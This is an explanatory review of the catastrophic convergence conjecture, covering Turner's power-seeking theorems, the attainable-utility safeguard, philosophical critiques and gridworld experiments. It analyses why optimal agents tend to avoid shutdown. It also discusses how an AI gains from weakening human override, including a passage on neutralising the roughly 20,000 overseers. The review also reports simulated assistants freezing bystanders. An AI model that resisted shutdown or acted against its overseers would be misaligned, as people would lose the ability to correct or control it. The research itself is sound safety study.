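# The catastrophic convergence conjecture: formal statements, criticism and tests

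## What the conjecture claims and the argument behind it

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is a hypothesis in AI safety research about why a capable artificial agent with a flawed goal would do enormous harm rather than merely do its job badly. Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University who posts as TurnTrout, published it on the forum LessWrong in February 2020 as part of a sequence of posts called "Reframing Impact". TurnTrout (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, stated it as follows: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

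The argument is roughly that an agent can get more of almost anything it wants by controlling more of the world. As it takes control, people lose it and can no longer get what they want. The first step predates Turner's work. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gain power, a pattern researchers now call instrumental convergence. Researchers also already knew that optimising hard for an imperfect measure gives disappointing results (Goodhart's law), but that does not explain why the results should be disastrous rather than just second-rate. Turner proposed the conjecture to explain this. He gave arguments for it and put his credence at 70%, but he did not prove it.

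### Reward, optimal policies and power in a small example

TurnTrout's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019) introduces the basic concepts with a toy world. An agent can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are states the agent can never leave. A model made of states, actions and the transitions between states is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

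A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving a number to each state. Suppose candy is worth 0.6, waiting 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and the hug 0.3. The best choice depends on the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later reward. At γ = 1/2, a reward one turn away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two turns away counts a quarter as much. If we scale these weights to add up to 1, candy yields 0.6, while waiting and then eating chocolate yields 0.1(1 − γ) + 0.9γ. Candy is better when γ is below 0.625, and chocolate when γ is above it.

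A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible. In this example, "wait, then chocolate" is optimal at γ = 0.7 and stays optimal however close γ gets to 1, which makes it Blackwell-optimal. An agent that cares about the far future follows a Blackwell-optimal policy, and Turner bases his definitions on such policies.

Attainable utility is Turner's term for how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation. For a far-sighted agent with the rewards above, it is about 0.9 at the start and falls to 0.6 once the agent eats the candy. Power, in the informal sense, is the ability to achieve many different goals, so one way to measure it is to average attainable utility over many goals. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). A far-sighted agent's average attainable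 utility is therefore 3/4 at the start, where it can reach three endpoints, 2/3 after waiting, and 1/2 after eating the candy. Waiting is thus power-seeking compared with eating the candy. It is also optimal for two thirds of the random goals, because the agent reaches two of the three endpoints by waiting. Turner's theorems on power-seeking extend this counting argument to much larger worlds, under certain conditions.

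An action counts as power-seeking in this sense only relative to other actions, and a policy can gain power at one step and discard it at the next. Turner's example is a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money.

### What the words in the conjecture mean

A "goal" in the conjecture is a reward function. Turner calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal (far-sighted optimal) policies do what people want. A single such policy that departs from what people want makes the goal unaligned, even if another is harmless. Turner adapted this definition from the researcher Evan Hubinger.

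Turner first worded the conjecture in terms of "outer alignment", which concerns whether a training objective matches its designer's intentions. He later called that wording a mistake. He had meant "impact alignment", which concerns whether the system's behaviour is good for people, whatever the system is trying to do.

The drawings in the post, which TurnTrout transcribed for his own website, define a catastrophe as anything that "destroys your ability to get what you want". An *objective* catastrophe does this to many agents at once. For example, before an asteroid strike, humans, AIs and trout can all survive and look at blue things, and humans and AIs can also build red cubes. Afterwards, none of them can do any of this. The agents need not exist, since smashing an empty fish tank still destroys a fish's ability to live there. By contrast, an agent that values only universes in which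 nobody has ever tied a shoe suffers a catastrophe when someone ties one, but other agents can still get what they want.

Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are objective ones. On this view, human values are largely additive over time and space, so a bad event in one place does not stop people from making things better elsewhere, and people who still have energy, resources and competence can build a good future. The argument depends on something like this, because if a narrow loss could ruin human prospects while leaving our general abilities intact, an agent could cause a catastrophe without affecting anyone's power. Martín Soto, in a comment on the post, objected that people do regard the Holocaust as a permanent loss to the value of the universe. That seems right, but Soto also granted that the future can still get better, and Turner's argument requires little more than that.

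Andrew Jacob Sauer also objected that using the word "catastrophe" for both an asteroid strike and the actions of a malicious agent hides an important difference. An asteroid strike would also end torture, while an agent that wanted to harm us could do far worse than kill everyone. Given a choice between releasing such an agent and releasing one that turns the world into paperclips, Sauer would release the paperclip-maker, even though that makes catastrophe nearly certain. Turner agreed with this choice but kept the word. The conjecture is therefore about people losing their prospects, and it does not rank the ways of losing them.

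### Why not everyone can be king

Turner argues that the conjecture follows from two sub-claims. The first is that humans' long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high while they still control the future. The second is that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from humans only to gain power for their own goals. So if human prospects have collapsed, humans must have lost control, and if an optimal agent took that control, it did so to gain power.

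The sub-claim about human prospects depends on what "control" means. If it means only the ability to get what one wants, the sub-claim is true by definition and adds nothing to the argument. If it means something more concrete, such as holding the territory, the money and the off-switches, the sub-claim is a prediction, which could be wrong, that people who hold these things will not wreck their own future.

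The claim that catastrophe is common among unaligned goals comes from an argument about competition for resources, since neither sub-claim implies it. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they are not allies, just as two agents who each want to drink all the coffee are not allies. Most of the things Ogre might want to do require resources. Giant keeps Ogre away from those resources to protect its own power, so Ogre gains by removing Giant from power.

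Most agents do not want power for its own sake, but Turner argues that "the same resource competition usually applies" to them. A machine whose goal is paperclips and a machine whose goal is staples need the same metal. They may start on opposite sides of the planet and take a long time to come into conflict, but he expects that they will. The post uses a settlement to illustrate the effect on the loser. If I seize your land and hire guards, I have more options than before, including handing the land back, while you have fewer because you can do very little with it.

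This argument is intuitive, and one of its steps holds only usually. Turner's 2019 post acknowledges that his results do not prove that power-seeking is bad for other agents. He also gave a case where the argument fails. In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* (2021), he splits the universe into two halves that cannot affect each other, with people in one and an AI in the other. The AI's utility is the sum of what happens in each half. Whatever people do only adds a constant to that sum, so an AI that weighs the causal effects of its actions has no reason to seek power over them. This holds even if its goal is badly wrong and its half of the universe turns out worthless by human standards. The danger therefore depends on how the environment connects the agents as well as on the AI's goal.

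### The exceptions, and two claims in one sentence

Turner grants several exceptions. A reward function for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy is unaligned but causes no catastrophe. An "evil" reward function, one that values harm to humans in itself, has a catastrophic optimal policy, but the goal causes the catastrophe, not a need for power. An AI might also cause a catastrophe by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. Turner considers a single smart AI acting on the world and leaves out the risks that arise when many actors deploy similar systems. The conjecture applies to agents that optimise a reward function in the real world or another sufficiently complex multi-agent environment, so it does not cover an agent that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

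The conjecture makes two separate claims, each with its own exceptions. The frequency claim is that most unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and goals satisfied by inaction are exceptions to it. The causal claim is that those policies are catastrophic because of power-seeking, and evil goals are exceptions to it. Either claim could be true without the other, since catastrophe could be common but have several causes, or be rare but always result from power-seeking.

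Joe Collman warned in a comment on the post that readers might accept the weak version of the conjecture and then draw conclusions that only the strong version supports. Collman compared the conjecture with the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but it does not follow that people teleported there with oxygen would tend to live, since other things would kill them. Similarly, power-seeking might explain why unaligned agents cause catastrophes even if removing it would not prevent them. Collman proposed an official rewording, taken from Turner's own clarification, which says that when a goal that is not evil has a catastrophic optimal policy, the policy is catastrophic because it seeks power. "Because" is still ambiguous in this version, so the causal claim needs a counterfactual reading, in which the catastrophe would not happen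 without the power-seeking.

### Why the proposed safeguard needs the causal claim

Turner wanted the conjecture for a practical purpose, a safeguard called attainable utility preservation. Writing as TurnTrout, he summarises it as telling an agent to make paperclips "but don't gain power". The agent earns the reward for its task minus a penalty for changing what it can do. In an early formal version, the penalty for action a in state s is λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅), where Q measures how well the agent could still pursue some auxiliary goal, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Turner described an experiment to Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. In it, an agent can shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it. A penalty based on randomly generated auxiliary goals favours the longer path, though nobody told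 the agent that boxes matter. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similarly cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. By the 2021 interview, he was less hopeful about using the method on very capable systems, partly because competing firms would be tempted to loosen the penalty.

The causal claim is the step from "gains no power" to "causes no catastrophe". TurnTrout's *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020) argues, under the heading "The two paragraphs this sequence was written to communicate", that given the conjecture, an agent that does not want to gain power has no incentive to cause catastrophes. The frequency claim cannot support this inference, because it gives a reason to want a safeguard but no reason to think that a penalty on gaining power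 works. If the moon comparison holds, an agent under the penalty could still cause a catastrophe by some other route.

Agents seek power to get more of what they want, so an optimiser under pressure to avoid general power may find a plan that makes it far better at achieving its own goal without raising its measured ability to do anything else. In the same post, Turner concedes that such a plan could still be disastrous, and he proposes penalising increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. This proposal changes the meaning of "power" in the causal claim from average ability across many goals to the ability to achieve one.

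### A candidate formal version

Turner never turned the conjecture into a formula. What follows is a reconstruction, and others are possible. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let B(R) be the set of Blackwell-optimal policies for R. Call a policy catastrophic if, after the agent has followed it for a long time, human attainable utility is below some fraction c of what it would have been under a baseline policy. The frequency claim is then:

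> Pr( every policy in B(R) is catastrophic, given that R is unaligned ) > 1/2

For the causal claim, forbid the agent to raise its power more than an amount k above what the baseline would give it, and let B(R, k) be the best far-sighted policies that remain. With δ a small number:

> Pr( no policy in B(R, k) is catastrophic, given that R is unaligned and not evil, and that every policy in B(R) is catastrophic ) ≥ 1 − δ

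The causal claim is trivial if k is so small that the agent can do nothing. It becomes interesting when k is large enough for the agent to do useful work, so Turner supposes in his plan for the safeguard that catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable policies do.

Writing the claims out exposes the choices that the original sentence leaves open:

- The distribution over goals. Rewards drawn at random, rewards that engineers would write down, and whatever goals training produces could give very different frequencies. Some families of goals may contain no aligned member at all. Turner suspects this of reward functions that simply add up the pixel values of a webcam image.
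- The threshold c. Suppose an AI takes the rest of the galaxy and leaves people to flourish on Earth. They have lost nearly all the resources they might have used, and may live very well. "Destroys" does not settle whether that counts.
- Some optimal policies or all of them. A reward function that gives every state the same number makes every policy optimal, including the ruinous ones. If one bad optimal policy is enough, this indifferent goal counts as catastrophic, and no incentive to seek power is involved. The formula above says "every" for that reason, at the price of ignoring goals that merely permit disaster.
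- The class of environments. "Sufficiently complex" does not exclude the universe in two halves.
- The baseline. A commenter with the username Pattern noted that an inaction goal is harmless only until someone installs it in the system that was supposed to deflect an asteroid. Filan raised a related puzzle, from work by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door, and wind will now break a vase inside unless it closes the door again. If the comparison is with doing nothing from this moment on, the broken vase has become the default, and the penalty discourages the agent from preventing it.

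### Turner's credences in 2020

In the closing post of the sequence, TurnTrout gave the original one-sentence conjecture a credence of 70%. The sentence combines the frequency claim with the causal claim, so his confidence in each must have been at least 70%. If the conjecture holds, he thought there was an 85% chance that the conceptual version of attainable utility preservation prevents catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the safeguard works. In a footnote to the 70% figure, he mentions that Krakovna had intuitions pointing the other way.

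Turner gave a 75% probability to the claim that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning algorithms on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward.) In a footnote, he admits that his theorems cover only optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely, which is not realistic, and he relies instead on "strong intuitive arguments". He has since added a notice at the top of the conjecture post, in which he calls the post's treatment of reward functions as goals a misconception.

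## What the theorems on power-seeking prove and what critics find missing

The first step of the conjecture is that most goals give an agent a reason to gain power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of that step for optimal policies in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The results below come from the version published in 2021. Philosophers who have examined the paper since mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much of the argument for catastrophe it supports.

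### POWER and a choice about shutdown

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

> POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

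Suppose an agent can enter a permanent shutdown state or a hallway that leads to three permanent end states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. At shutdown the agent collects the same reward r forever, so V* is r/(1 − γ), the POWER formula reduces to the average of r, and POWER is 1/2. From the hallway the agent will go to the best of the three end states, so POWER is the average of the largest of three rewards, which is 3/4. Neither value depends on γ.

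The optimal choice depends on γ. Write S for the reward at shutdown, H for the reward in the hallway and M for the best reward among the three end states. Shutdown is optimal when S is greater than (1 − γ)H + γM, which has probability 1/2 − γ/4. When γ is near 0, the agent effectively compares only shutdown with the hallway, and each is equally likely to be better. As γ approaches 1, the hallway's reward stops mattering, and shutdown is optimal only if it is the best of the four permanent states, which is true for 1 in 4 reward functions.

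### What "most" means

To avoid assuming that rewards are uniformly random, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. The example has six states (the starting point, shutdown, the hallway and three end states), so six different numbers allow 720 assignments. For an agent with γ close enough to 1, shutting down is optimal in 180 of them and entering the hallway is optimal in the other 540.

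In their sense, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family of assignments, at least as many agree with it as disagree. They treat probability distributions over reward functions the same way. The definition is weaker than it sounds because a tie is enough. Where one set of options is strictly larger than the other, they prove only that at least one family has a strict majority. The count also weights every assignment equally, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier in practice.

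### The two main results

The first result is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. An "option" is a record of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent can do from state A into something it can do from state B, then B has at least as much POWER as A for most reward functions. The proof takes each reward function under which A has more POWER and swaps the rewards in the same way, which gives a reward function under which B has more. No two reward functions get the same partner, so B has more POWER under at least as many reward functions as A does.

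The second result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach each set of options only by taking the corresponding action. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second.

Both results hold at every discount rate, but they need an exact match. The shutdown example does not quite provide one, because shutdown is one turn away and the end states are two. If we add a one-turn corridor before shutdown, both results apply. For the original layout, Turner and colleagues have a further theorem about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the case γ = 1. Such agents ignore what happens on the way and tend to end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes, so they tend to avoid shutdown whenever several other permanent outcomes are available.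 In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once gets one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's score.

Randomness can prevent the exact match between sets of options that the theorem requires. If one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, the player can no longer guarantee any particular final screen, so the living player's options no longer contain an exact copy of certain death. Turner and colleagues list irregular randomness among the obstacles to applying their theorem.

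The action that keeps the most POWER can also be suboptimal for most reward functions. On a one-way street with four parking spaces, for example, a car in the first space can still reach all four, so staying there keeps the most POWER. But a far-sighted driver stays only if the first space is the best of the four, which is true for a quarter of reward functions. The theorem about long-run outcomes does not cover the driver's first choice, because it requires a fork whose branches lead to separate places, and a driver who waits can still reach every space down the road. Turner and colleagues prove the same point with their own small environment, in which the action that gains more POWER is optimal for only a third of uniformly random reward functions.

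### Where the proof stops

The theorems concern a single agent in an environment with no other agents, so no one else can lose power. In the discussion section, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offer no proof, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others.

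The theorems show that, in environments with the right structure, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown. To infer the frequency claim from this, we also need a reason to think that avoiding shutdown ruins people's prospects.

### The stronger claim that Thorstad asks for

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, which predicts that many agents will pursue certain things because those things are useful for many goals. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue some values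 so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He makes three objections to using the 2021 theorems to support this claim.

Thorstad's first objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop an agent already pursuing something disastrous, but it does not show that the agent would pursue anything disastrous. An agent might want power in Turner's sense to help people or save the whales. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown, but the theorems do not show that they would. This objection applies directly to the frequency claim, even for perfectly optimal agents with random goals, though it shows only that the claim lacks support, not that it is false.

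The second objection, threat durability, is that a designer could change the number of end states on each side. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, we could replace shutdown with a lobby that leads to six harmless end states. Each of the nine end states is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one is on the harmless side are now 6 to 3, up from 1 to 3. The lobby also has more POWER than the hallway, 6/7 compared with 3/4.

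Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would choose Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents prefer, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

A reasonable reply to the first half is that Dreamland is safe and permanent only by stipulation, whereas in reality somebody has to keep the machine running. An agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have a reason to protect its power supply, and so to act in the world it shares with everyone else. The second half is harder to answer. A defender can say that goals about paperclips or staples distinguish between many states of the outside world and hardly at all between ways of counting sheep. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents want, and counting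 permutations was meant to avoid such assumptions. Threat durability therefore also applies to the frequency claim, which depends on how we divide the world into states.

Thorstad's third objection is the "motivational inertness" of permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, so we may learn nothing about it from the values it would have if someone shuffled them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. These are the same odds as in the shutdown example, yet nobody concludes that he is lucky not to be a criminal. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some assignments far more likely than others, and he argues that training could do the same for an AI.

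If every assignment of rewards has equal weight, the frequency is just a count, and the objection does not affect the frequency claim. If we count only the goals that developers and training actually produce, which are the ones that matter for real systems, the objection applies in full. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither side has much evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can state the objection, but not that it would act on it with real power at stake.

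### Random goals without a drive to survive

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that goals are random and still finds little support for the usual list of instrumental drives. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who desires each way the world could turn out to a random degree. These degrees are independent, have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

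Gallow finds three biases once there are more acts or later choices:

- Sia is somewhat likelier to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- She tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them she can later choose between two outcomes by her present lights, and if she changes them she will get a fixed one. With identically distributed desires, she keeps them two times in three.
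- She tends to make choices that allow more choices later.

The last bias reproduces the shutdown example. Sia has four plans, three of which begin with the hallway, so she chooses shutdown 1 time in 4. But a bias towards having more choices later can also favour risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette that kills her with probability 1/6 and, if she survives, gives her the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably play. Gallow similarly doubts that these biases favour eliminating humanity, because other agents force decisions on us, so a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices.

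He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is not at all likely to say either.

Gallow grants that goals are random, so his argument challenges the frequency claim on its most favourable reading. It cannot refute the claim, because he assigns no probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence would face, and the conjecture is about agents in the real world. Other philosophers have questioned steps that he does not challenge. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments first need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

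### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He models an agent moving through a decision tree towards a final outcome, instead of using the reward functions of reinforcement learning. At each point the agent has a set of "lotteries", the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about, and it has more power when this set is larger. Tarsney proves a separate result for each of four definitions of "larger". The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from any distribution that treats outcomes alike, rules out no possible function and almost never produces complete indifference.

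| Position A gives more power than position B if A's lotteries... | Given a choice between them, a random agent... |
|---|---|
| include all of B's and some others | is more likely to choose A |
| extend beyond B's in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| include all of B's and some others, once we relabel outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| extend beyond B's in every direction, once we relabel outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

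The third row is close to the condition Turner and colleagues use, and it gives the weakest result. Tarsney gives an example in which a draw occurs even though one set is strictly larger after relabelling.

With some idealisation, these results imply a preference for survival. A dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival never removes an option. This is compatible with Gallow's roulette example, in which Sia loses her later choices by playing safe, because Tarsney compares survival with death in cases where survival requires giving up nothing else.

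He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer without more information about their goals. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We cannot say which position has more power until we know which sort of agent is more common, so instrumental convergence gives no prediction in many real choices.

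The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AIs with a good chance of such power than about AIs in a world of many competing actors. This suits the conjecture quite well, since Turner had in mind a single very capable AI acting on the world. But Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. It need not always do so, since friends ordering a pizza together all have absolute power over it if each would defer to anyone who suggested a topping.

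### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) is the most direct attempt to avoid counting goals. It starts from people's ability to switch an AI off or change its goal. If they intervene with probability v, and intervening reduces the agent's expected achievement by L, the overall expected loss is d = vL. With a 10% chance of an override that destroys half of what the agent would have achieved, the loss is 5%, whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples. Other things equal, the agent does better if people are less likely to intervene.

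Being overridden can work against very different goals, but Clark does not claim that it works against every goal. The goal must require the agent to keep operating for some time, and human welfare must not be part of satisfying it. The agent must also expect that being overridden would neither teach it anything useful about its goal nor correct its mistakes, nor benefit it in any other way. Clark concedes that with these conditions the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition.

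Within those conditions, the argument avoids Gallow's questions about how to distribute probability over desires, because it applies to each goal separately. It also helps answer the objection from motivational inertness, since it doesn't appeal to goals that the agent might have had instead. The condition about mistakes doesn't restrict the argument for optimal policies, because they make no mistakes for an overseer to correct. A real system does make mistakes, and one that knows this may have good reason to want oversight. Extending the argument from optimal policies to real agents therefore raises Thorstad's question again about which goals and beliefs training produces.

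Clark's argument leaves open the gap that Thorstad calls premise shifting. It shows that the agent would gain from a weaker override, but not what the agent will do. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. Removing humanity would eliminate the loss d, but the agent would also lose whatever people supply, such as electricity, hardware and maintenance. If those supplies are worth more to the agent than d, removal is worse than compliance, even if it took no resources and was certain to succeed. The agent would lose much less by neutralising only the overseers. Clark estimates that the frontier laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion.

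## Whether power-seeking is what makes the outcome catastrophic

The theorems on power-seeking don't settle whether people lose anything when an agent gains power. If power means a share of the world, they do, because one party's share can rise only if someone else's falls. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher whom Turner quotes in the conjecture post, expects people's share of the universe's resources to roughly match their share of power when space colonisation begins. On Turner's definition, though, everyone's power can rise at once, for example when somebody builds a road.

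### Two agents on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER, Turner's formal measure, to two agents in small simulated worlds. POWER assumes that an agent acts optimally, but with two agents the best policy for each depends on what the other does, and there may be several stable combinations. They avoided this by having the agents learn in turn. A "human" agent first learned the best policy for its reward function while the "AI" moved at random. They then froze the human's policy and optimised the AI against it. They repeated this for many pairs of random reward functions and averaged the reward each agent received from each starting position. The set-up represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively fixed while it learns.

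The smallest world is a 3×3 grid. Each agent can stand on any of the nine cells, even the same one, which makes 81 joint states. If the two agents always have identical reward functions, their POWERs necessarily match in every state, because they move at the same time and collect the same rewards. In this case, the human has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than when the positions are reversed (0.914), so it gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

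If the reward functions are independent, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across the 81 states is about −0.5, so positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human, even though neither agent aims to harm the other. The experimenters also gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation rose to zero at a β of about 0.2, although another way of mixing the rewards could give a different figure.

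The third post in the series moves the agents to a maze with 31 cells, keeps their goals independent, and adds a rule that they can't occupy the same cell. The correlations were:

| | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents, because each has fewer options when they stand side by side and both do better apart. It makes the conflict worse for far-sighted agents, because it lets the AI trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the AI's POWER is highest in the states where it is positioned to do so. This effect appeared rather abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. This result supports the conjecture best, because the conjecture concerns far-sighted agents.

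The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each agent's reward depends on where both of them stand, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces different rewards. When the agents can overlap, this is the only way they affect each other, and it isn't much like competition for metal or land. The correlations also don't measure how much the human loses. In one maze comparison, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI stands in a corridor and 0.653 when it stands at a junction, where it has more options. A human who ignored the rewards would average 0.5, so neither position is close to a catastrophe.

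Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. A reader asked whether two agents with identical plans for a house might still fight to protect themselves, because neither can be sure that the other would finish the job. Harris conceded that the model isn't much use for such cases, because the AI has perfect information about the human's policy. The AI is also always dominant, and the human never adapts to it. Harris considers this a useful model of the long-run limit, but not of a transition in which people can still respond.

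### Harm from an assistant that isn't seeking power for itself

An AI can also reduce one person's power while helping another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one person, the user, who shares a space with a second person, the bystander. They measured control by "empowerment", roughly how much a person's next three moves determine the state of the world afterwards, so someone locked in a cupboard has almost none. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the moves and the resulting state.

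The world is a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears somewhere else once they reach it. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander has less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. They tried 100 random layouts for each set of abilities:

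| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always mean more harm. The 96% comes from assistants that froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way of the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations already included random movement by the bystander.

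Other harms were less direct. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box shut the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Whether this last case counts as harm depends on the baseline. An assistant moving boxes at random would probably free the bystander, but with no assistant the bystander would be just as stuck.

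Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the random assistant does, and if the resulting losses exceed everything the bystander gains elsewhere. This nearly follows from adding up the gains and losses, and it does not show how often real environments offer such trades. An earlier version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, reports that the bystander can lose reward as well as influence.

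These results are a problem for any claim that people lose power only when an AI gains it, because an assistant that leaves a box where it is has gained nothing. But the causal claim is about catastrophes, and a blocked square on a small grid is not a catastrophe. A closer parallel would be a very capable AI that served a small group and took control of everything on the group's behalf. For everyone else that could be a catastrophe in Turner's sense, and a defender of the conjecture can reasonably say that the AI caused it by seeking power, though for its users.

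The safeguard is more vulnerable than the causal claim, because a penalty on the AI's own power might not cover power that the AI passes straight to its users. One alternative is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also significantly reduced the user's reward, and it requires someone to decide how much weight each person gets.

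### The closest theorem about catastrophe

None of these experiments involves a catastrophe. The nearest formal result that does is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper represents a designer's preferences over outcomes as a true reward function with values between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy reward, based on code, human feedback or anything else the designer supplies in advance. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are "consequentialist", meaning they depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them.

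Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. "Primordial value" is what the designer can expect from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot doing this might change the world beyond recognition. They assume that the first baseline is much better than the second, set a safety threshold between the two, and call performance below it catastrophic.

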